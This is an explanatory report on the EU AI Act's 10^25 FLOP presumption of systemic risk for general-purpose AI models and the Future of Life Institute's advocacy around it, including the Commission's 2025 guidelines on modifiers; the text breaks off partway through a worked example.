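# The Future of Life Institute on the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP Threshold for Systemic Risk

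## How the 10^25 FLOP threshold works

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other companies' products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Every company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market must disclose some information about it. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it for such risks, reduce the ones it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act identifies these models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which is ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic.

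The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that lobbies in Brussels over which models the AI Act should cover. Its stated aim, on its *About us* page, is to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The threshold matters to FLI because the Act's duties on extreme risks apply only to models in the stricter class. FLI states its own positions in its formal submissions to EU bodies. It also runs a public website about the Act, where its posts mostly explain the law, and a newsletter that mostly summarises other people's work.

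### Training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds text through the model as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the predictions. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in this process, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs.

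Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. For most language models a simple rule comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token of training. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4.

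Two older models make good illustrations, because their developers published both numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B (2024), with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

GPT-3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold. Llama has only 2.3 times as many parameters, so most of the difference comes from the training data, of which Meta used 52 times as much. A limit on model size alone would not have captured that difference in data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention, as one advantage of compute, that it combines the number of parameters and the number of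 training examples into a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines are non-binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule must use the number of active parameters for them. The rule also covers a single training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which contains the relevant part of the Act's preamble, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) among the things to include. A model whose main training run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and whose fine-tuning uses another 2 × 10^24 therefore exceeds the threshold.

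### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers tied the stricter class to training compute rather than test results, and Recital 111 gives most of their reasons. People may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release, and when the Act entered into force training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Compute can also be estimated from a training plan, whereas a capability test needs an at least partly finished model. Developers of large models have to reserve their computing resources well before training starts, so a regulator can have some information about a model before its release.

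Training compute is only a rough measure of capability, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A threshold that picked out the most capable models in 2024 will therefore pick out a different group later. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what tools it can operate. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach at present. Recital 111 treats the threshold as an initial one, for the Commission to adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The recital gives reasons for using compute but not for setting the threshold at 10^25.

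### From the number to the stricter class

Strictly speaking, the legal test is about capability. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a GPAI model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The 10^25 figure comes in only as a presumption: above it, the law takes a model to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. (The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.)

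The threshold applies only to general-purpose models. A model that can only forecast the weather does not become a systemic-risk model, however much compute its developer uses to train it. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. GPT-3's training compute falls between the two figures.

The definition refers to "the most advanced models", which is a moving standard, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it does not mean a fixed level of capability. But the presumption's threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. As developers train larger models, more of the models above the threshold will be some way behind the best, and the presumption will fit them less well.

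A model can also have the capabilities that belong in the stricter class while falling below the compute threshold. Suppose a developer finds a much more efficient training method and matches the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, Article 51 puts that model in the stricter class at once because of its capabilities. But the Commission notes in the guidelines that, until it adopts further criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify. The trigger is either the 10^25 FLOP threshold or a related test for companies that modify a systemic-risk model. The developer would therefore have no duty to report the model, and the Commission would have to find it.

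**Notification.** *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The second trigger matters more in practice because, under the guidelines, providers should estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model exists. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking the total during training and for the rest of the model's life. This is broader than Recital 111, which refers to compute used before deployment. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

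If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model once it learns of it, and may fine the provider for not notifying. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them.

Along with the notification, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 52, the provider bears the burden of proof and must show, with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, that the model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

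A provider's obvious argument is that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects providers to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises them to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one at 10^26 FLOP.

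A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the most natural argument for this, that safeguards, in place or planned, are a reason to leave the model out of the class. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating, and the safeguards count towards that duty. This seems right as a reading of the law, since otherwise the companies with the best safety measures would escape the obligation to maintain them. However, it leaves providers little room to show that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk.

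The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties will have applied since the model met the condition. Before a rejection, the provider can read a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

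The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a smaller model can pose systemic risk through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks in many steps.

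Annex XIII of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, contains seven criteria for these decisions:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
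- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Of the seven criteria, only market reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Even then, the Commission has to make an overall decision based on all seven criteria. If it designates the model, the designation takes effect when it informs the provider, who can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest and must give new reasons.

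### What the stricter class adds

The duties of all GPAI providers are mostly about information. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models)
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
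- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-source developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must meet the documentation duties as well as the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

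The new obligations are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Article 55* page. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

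The Commission's 2024 answers suggest what a provider should look for by giving examples of systemic risk, such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. These risks are much closer to FLI's concerns than copyright policies are. Article 53 does not require providers of models outside the systemic-risk class to look for them.

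Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 but left these rules unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks every passage that the Omnibus altered and shows no changes in Articles 51, 52 or 53, so the presumption still begins at 10^25 FLOP. The main changes were to other parts of the Act. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the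 rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on a system's purpose, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus also kept the Commission's power to change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

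## FLI's case for covering all general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI. It regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, which works for software that sorts job applications but not for a model that can do that and hundreds of other things. FLI raised the problem that August in a formal submission, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). FLI wrote that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", so the law should require a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

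By 2022 FLI was drafting its own articles for the Act. In *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) and, two months later, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), it proposed that the law cover general-purpose systems "by default", because software moves into new fields faster than the EU can pass laws. Providers would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and pass an assessment by an outside body. The second paper graphs the training compute of leading systems to show how fast they were growing, but FLI did not suggest using compute to decide which systems to regulate.

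FLI took a similar position with nine other civil society groups in an open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The signatories wanted every provider of a general-purpose system to meet all of the high-risk requirements, however it made the system available to others. Companies using the system would remain responsible for matters specific to their use, such as human oversight. The signatories' argument relies heavily on the claim that there were "only a handful of providers", all of them very well-resourced. If that is true, applying the same rules to every provider would not burden small ones. But the claim was already a bit overstated in 2022, since BLOOM, one of the letter's own examples of a general-purpose system, came from an open research collaboration, and it gets weaker as more organisations train such models.

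### The July 2023 position paper

Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk's *FLI Position Paper* (2023) is FLI's fullest formal statement on general-purpose AI from before the threshold existed. By July 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each had their own version of the law and were negotiating a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council treated general-purpose AI as one category, while the Parliament had added new duties for a separate category, foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) described this addition as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

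Brakel and Uuk proposed a single definition that merged the two texts. It would cover any AI system, including open-source ones, that people can use in, and adapt to, a wide range of distinct tasks, including some that its developer did not design it for. Brakel and Uuk included the word "distinct" to keep the category small, and called it "crucial to capturing only the most disruptive systems". The definition would cover GPT-4, which could analyse legal texts, write code and control robots, but not a generative system built for one narrow purpose. They also wanted the law to cover systems that plan or act, and gave the example of a language model that chemists had adapted to synthesise molecules. The definition set no numerical threshold, so a company with a moderately versatile model would have had to judge for itself whether the range of tasks was wide enough.

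The Parliament's definition of a foundation model relied on training with "broad data at scale". Brakel and Uuk objected that a model trained in simulated environments, with much less use of large datasets, might still perform general functions. They suggested a definition based on capabilities, covering models designed for generality of output that can accomplish, or be adapted to, a wide range of distinct tasks.

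Training compute is also an input, and the broader form of the same objection applies to it, because a more efficient training method can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. The specific form does not apply, because training in a simulation uses computation like any other training, and those operations count towards the total.

In the trilogue, FLI supported the Council's text on scope because that text did not divide general-purpose AI into classes. It preferred the Parliament's rules on governance, reporting and transparency for foundation models, but wanted them to apply to all general-purpose systems. It opposed a clause in the Council's text that would have let providers avoid their obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Brakel and Uuk argued that large companies would write the exclusion and leave smaller companies downstream to do the compliance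 work.

Brakel and Uuk also wanted more outside scrutiny than the Council, which would have let providers assess their own compliance. Under FLI's proposal, an accredited body would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and auditors would test the system for dangerous capabilities, possible use as a weapon and risks to society as a whole. The provider could release the system only after certification. The argument was that large models develop capabilities their developers don't expect, and that one flaw can spread to many sectors. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged the need for independent audits before release. The final Act requires providers to evaluate systemic-risk models but does not require an outside certificate before release.

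Under FLI's proposal, a company that changed someone else's system could itself become a provider. Brakel and Uuk supported two tests from the negotiating texts. In the Council's version, a company became a provider if it put a general-purpose system on the market as a high-risk system or as part of one. In the Parliament's version, it became a provider if it substantially modified a system that was not high-risk and made it high-risk. Both tests depend on what the system is for, whereas the Commission's later test for modifiers uses compute. The original developer would keep some responsibility. It would have to run "know your customer" checks, asking customers about their intended uses and planned modifications, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk.

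### Would two classes distort how companies release models?

Brakel and Uuk wanted a single class mainly because of the incentives that separate classes would create. If foundation models carried duties that other general-purpose systems did not, and only systems that other companies could build on counted as foundation models, a developer could avoid those duties by denying other companies access. It would lose some customers but would not have to change the model. Brakel and Uuk feared that developers would temporarily shut out small European companies for this reason, and that the law would favour one business model over another. They added that many developers don't decide beforehand whether to sell a system directly or through other companies' products.

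They illustrated the problem by classifying three leading systems:

| System | Foundation model? | Only generative? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No, available only as a stand-alone product | Yes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Yes | No, it can work as an agent |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind, then unreleased) | Unknown | No |

Under this classification, Claude would be exempt from the duties that GPT-4, a direct competitor, had to meet. Nobody could classify Gemini because Google DeepMind had not yet released it.

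The entry for Claude is questionable because Claude was not only a stand-alone product. Anthropic had offered it to other companies through a developer interface since March 2023. The Parliament's definition also covered models that *can* be adapted to many tasks, and Claude could be, whether or not Anthropic allowed it. On that reading, a developer would gain nothing by withholding its model from European companies. FLI's argument works only if regulators look at how a company distributes its model, which is not the obvious reading of the Parliament's text.

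Brakel and Uuk did not discuss dividing models by compute, and their argument mostly does not work against such a division. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold whether its developer puts it in an app, sells access to other companies or publishes the weights. Denying European start-ups access to the model would not reduce the compute used to train it.

The more general point still applies, which is that a lighter class attracts companies that can easily get into it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers may game compute thresholds instead of dealing with risks. Cohere has an interest in the matter because it develops language models, but simple arithmetic supports the warning for models close to the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the threshold by cutting its training data by slightly more than a sixth, and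 would probably lose little capability. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to give up 90% of its compute, and probably its place among the leading models. It could not easily hide the compute instead, because training compute is easy to measure, verify and trace, as ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* emphasises. So the distortion from a compute threshold is probably real but limited to models near it.

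The final Act presumes that a model has high market impact once it reaches 10,000 registered business users, which brings back something like the incentive that worried FLI. A provider with 9,000 such users has a reason to stop accepting new ones, since keeping European companies out could lower its regulatory risk. The incentive is fairly weak, because market reach alone does not decide whether the Commission designates a model.

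### How the Act got two tiers

The negotiators moved away from FLI's single class in the autumn of 2023. After a trilogue on 24 October, they seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models, and the Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. In early November, Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a special regime for "high-impact" foundation models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the proposal would have given the Commission exclusive power to enforce certain duties on foundation models and required it to use adversarial evaluations for the high-impact ones.

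FLI published its own compute figures in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), dated 30 October and updated on 6 November. The policy is a general framework for any government, not a proposal for the AI Act. It has four safety levels. A model reaches a level by meeting its capability trigger or, for the top two levels, its compute trigger, which is 10^26 FLOP for the third level and 10^27 FLOP for the fourth. Models that count as "very capable foundation models" under the AI Act would also belong in the third level, whatever their compute. FLI wanted an international agency to be able to change the compute triggers, for example by lowering them as algorithms improve.

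FLI's framework reserves its 10^26 FLOP threshold, ten times the Act's, for duties much heavier than the Act's. Above it, a national authority must approve the developer's safety plan before training, and later approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. FLI's second level, which has no compute trigger, already requires registration and government safety audits for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities. The 10^26 figure therefore does not mean FLI wanted the Act's threshold set there. The framework does show that FLI had no objection in principle to classes with different burdens, or to using compute to help define them.

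In a later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposed that companies operating in the United States register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. He also proposed a limit of 10^27. This was a proposal for American policy, so we can't infer from it what FLI thought of the number in the AI Act.

In November 2023 it became doubtful whether the Act would contain any binding rules for these models. Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, rejected comprehensive regulation and proposed self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. At a meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency would not go beyond codes of conduct, while members of the Parliament wanted binding rules for models with systemic risk, according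 to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

FLI campaigned against the three governments. In *Miles Apart* (2023), a comparison of proposals, it found that their paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models and fell short of even the standard set by a recent US executive order. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, an article on its website, FLI argued that codes of conduct have no legal force and that the law should require both internal and external testing of models. Companies building on a model cannot repair its training data or basic design, so someone has to check these at the source. The article is about whether to regulate foundation models at all, and in it FLI took no position on whether there should be one class or two.

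The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December, and Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours. The deal included the two tiers and the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Almost immediately, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) criticized the threshold as too high in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, because it would cover only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models.

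### FLI after the agreement

FLI welcomed the deal. Its monthly newsletter, in the issue *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), called it "a major step forward" and approved of its rules for foundation models. A newsletter item is weaker evidence of FLI's position than a formal submission. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) later said that the Act covered general-purpose AI "thanks in large part to the advocacy of FLI" and its partners.

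The newsletter item does not mention the two tiers or the threshold. Three months later, in its *EU Commission Manifesto* (2024), FLI called the Act "a done deal" and turned to its implementation, but again did not comment on the threshold. FLI's web page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists its key documents on the law up to November 2024, but no title mentions the threshold. None of this is evidence that FLI thought 10^25 was too high, too low or about right.

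In the manifesto, FLI did use the two classes, asking the EU to revive a proposed directive on AI liability, with strict liability for GPAI models in the systemic-risk class and fault-based liability for others. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. FLI argued that the most capable models can cause unpredictable harm, that victims know far less about them than developers do, and that courts would struggle to decide how much care was enough. The proposal would also have given developers more reason to stay just below 10^25 FLOP, a drawback that FLI did not discuss.

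On 15 November 2024, FLI submitted its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), which covered, among other subjects, the panel's qualified alerts. These alerts can lead the Commission to designate models below the threshold for the stricter class. The Commission's draft rules required a qualified majority of the panel for an alert, and FLI asked for a simple majority. FLI argued that an alert does not automatically lead to designation, so a high bar would mainly cause deadlock and keep evidence of risks from reaching the Commission. The Commission has since recruited a panel of 60 experts, on which a simple majority is 31 votes.

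FLI also wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry before issuing an alert, and to publish its alerts without identifying the model or provider. The AI Office would then have to publish a summary of its decision on whether to act. FLI did not mention the compute threshold in the submission, and its proposals cover alerts about any model. But the voting rule matters most for models below 10^25 FLOP, because a model above the threshold is normally classified as posing systemic risk without an alert.

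## The 2025 consultation on models and providers

The Act defines a GPAI model by its generality but gives no test that a company could easily apply. It also recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The second gap matters to many companies. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own.

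The AI Office proposed answers on 22 April 2025 in a working paper, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. The Commission invited model providers, companies building on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities to comment by 22 May (European Commission, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

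### The April proposal

The AI Office proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or images and took more than 10^22 FLOP to train. It based the number on the Act's preamble, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general-purpose. The preamble doesn't define "large", so the European Commission looked at four existing models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 40, so 10^22 was a fairly rough choice.

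Providers could rebut the presumption that a model was general-purpose. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech produces text and might well exceed 10^22 FLOP, but its provider could point out that it does just one thing. Below that threshold, the AI Office would presume that a text or image model is not general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary.

For companies that modify someone else's model (downstream modifiers), the AI Office used a threshold of "a third of the training compute threshold for the original model". This means a third of 10^22 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^21, which the AI Office rounded to 3 × 10^21. The figure was the same for every original model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

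A modifier that exceeded this figure and put the modified model on the market would become a provider with the ordinary GPAI duties, but only for the modification. It would document the changes, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover the new data.

For a large model, 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP is a small amount of compute. Llama 3.1 405B would reach it after about 1.4 billion tokens of further training, less than a ten-thousandth of the text Meta originally trained it on.

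The AI Office proposed much higher figures for the systemic-risk duties. A modifier would take them on in either of two situations:

- The original model already posed systemic risk, and the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- The original model did not pose systemic risk, but its training compute and the modification's added up to more than 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

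In both situations the modifier would have to notify the European Commission and assess the risks of the whole model. The Commission reasoned that the original developer of a systemic-risk model could not be expected to foresee the effects of such a large modification. When the original model was below the threshold, its developer would not have had to assess systemic risks. The AI Office did not expect these rules to apply to many companies soon. It assumed that no downstream modification so far had significantly changed systemic risk, and that few or none had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

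All of this depends on what counts as training compute. The AI Office counted the activities listed in Recital 111 and added the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on. It excluded small test runs before the main training run, and scaffolding and other techniques that improve a finished model in use. Companies could estimate the total from their hardware use or with the formula based on parameters and tokens.

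### FLI's reading of the proposal

Three days later, FLI explained the working paper in *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a post on its AI Act website. The post is mostly a neutral summary, and it correctly describes the one-third rule as referring to a third of the compute at which a model is presumed general-purpose.

FLI ended by calling the preliminary guidelines "an important first step" and approving of their "targeted approach". It read them as confirming that "downstream industry is out of scope" for the systemic-risk duties at the current thresholds. European companies building on other developers' models could therefore expect not to need the Code of Practice, the voluntary document on how providers can comply.

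This was a reasonable forecast, but "confirming" is too strong. The AI Office had only assumed that few or no modifications were large enough, and the rule on combined compute could apply to a modifier who started with a model just below 10^25 FLOP.

The Future of Life Institute also wrote that no publicly available model met the modification thresholds. This was wrong for the lower threshold, which Llemma 7B, a mathematics model from 2023, meets. EleutherAI and academic researchers made it by training Meta's Code Llama 7B on another 200 billion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The AI Office had been more careful and wrote that "few" modifications might meet it.

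The post is an explainer, not a formal submission. It approves of sparing downstream companies, which fits FLI's earlier view that large developers should do most of the compliance work. In 2023, however, FLI supported tests for modifiers based on the modified system's purpose. The post does not discuss whether compute is a better test, or whether 10^22 FLOP or one third was the right level.

No FLI submission to the consultation appears to be public, although FLI has published comparable responses, such as its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). There are therefore no known FLI requests to check against the final guidelines.

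### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft's requests are public because of German lobbying rules. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (Lobbyregister, 2025), from the German parliament's lobbying register, lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the source of a three-page paper sent to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025. The paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, answers questions from the Commission's survey, so it is presumably Microsoft's response to the consultation or a version of it.

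Microsoft accepted compute as an "imperfect" proxy for the time being. It thought the alternatives were worse, because the amount of data is a poor guide to its quality and the amount of money invested is even less closely related to capability. It considered direct tests of capability the best measure in principle, but admitted that benchmarks become saturated and are replaced too quickly to provide legal certainty. It therefore wanted an optional capabilities-based route alongside the compute thresholds.

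Microsoft based this route for modified systemic-risk models on a draft of the Code of Practice. The draft would have let a company skip much of the safety work for a model derived from one that had already been through it, if the new model scored no higher on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft wanted this condition to apply to only a majority of the relevant benchmark categories, and suggested six, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and autonomy and tool use.

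That would be a considerable relaxation, because a modified model could improve a lot at software engineering and autonomous work and still meet the benchmark condition, as long as it did not improve in the other four categories. Those two categories are among the most relevant to the loss-of-control risks that concern FLI. The draft's other conditions would limit the effect, since the modifier also must not aim to increase general capabilities or foresee new systemic risks, but the benchmark condition is the easiest for an outsider to check.

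Microsoft also asked the AI Office to drop the rule on combined compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a small company that starts from a model just under 10^25 FLOP, makes a minor change and becomes responsible for the systemic risks of the whole model. Such a company might avoid even a safety improvement so that it stays below the threshold. This is a good objection, because a tiny amount of fine-tuning rarely makes a model much more dangerous, even if it takes the total past 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft's other objection, that modifiers may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, is weaker, since the AI Office had already made an exception for them.

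Finally, Microsoft wanted the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. In April, the Future of Life Institute had counted 11 providers worldwide with models above the threshold. That is not obviously a broad group, though whether it is too many depends on how narrowly one reads "the most advanced models". A tenfold increase would also have raised the AI Office's figure for modifiers of systemic-risk models to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft had an interest in these changes because it trains models and sells access to other developers' models, but some governments also wanted a higher threshold.

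Other industry groups disagreed about compute. The software association BSA (2025) warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and might misidentify which companies the law covers. AFME, a trade body for financial markets, agreed in its *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules* that compute was the best available measure of a modification, but wanted to exempt models adapted to narrow, domain-specific tasks.

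### The July guidelines

The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July 2025 and raised the figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It also changed the types of output that count, so a model now has to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this test an "indicative criterion", so some models that meet it may not count as general-purpose, and some that don't meet it may still count.

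The European Commission attributes the higher figure to its choice of example models. Some of the models behind the April figure came from academic groups or non-profits and were trained only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest examples and added six, which gave a new range of 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This reasoning concerns who the law should burden rather than how general a model is, since a research model is as general as a commercial model with the same abilities.

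The test for modifiers changed more, from a fixed compute figure in the April text to a proportion in the July text. A modifier now normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

The Commission argues for a proportion because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^21 for one with 405 billion. A fixed figure would therefore catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. With a proportion, the number of parameters roughly cancels out, so the result depends mainly on how much new training data the modifier uses compared with the original developer.

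The new test exempts many more modifications. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold at which a modifier takes on any provider duties rose from 1.4 billion tokens to about 5.2 trillion. Llemma was trained on 200 billion extra tokens, 8% of the roughly 2.5 trillion used to train its base model, so it would now be far below the threshold. FLI's April statement that no public model met the modification thresholds is therefore more accurate under the July test than under the one FLI was describing.

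If the modifier does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, fixed figures return:

| Original model | Modifier knows or can estimate its compute | Modifier cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic risk | A third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other GPAI model | A third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

These fallback figures can be much stricter than the normal test. For an original model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal threshold of one third is 2.7 × 10^24, or 80 times the fallback figure. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer how much compute the model used. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) advises original providers to consider which terms on modifications to add to their licence agreements, such as terms on performance information.

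A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties, as in April. But the European Commission removed the separate rule on combined compute, as Microsoft had wanted, though this does not show that Microsoft's response caused the change. The Commission did not adopt the 10^26 threshold or create a capabilities-based alternative, although it may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Microsoft also wanted no compute for synthetic data to be counted, but the Commission excluded only compute for publicly accessible data. For private synthetic data, developers of models near the systemic-risk threshold must count the compute for even the samples they discard.

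The Commission also simplified how it treats a provider's changes to its own model. Under the April proposal, a provider that used more than a third of the relevant threshold on further training would have created a distinct model, which would have needed its own documentation and risk assessment. Under the July guidelines, everything the provider does after the start of the main training run belongs to the same model, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date.

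### One model under both versions

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission has not designated the model. Another company, which knows this figure, trains the model further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and puts the result on the EU market.

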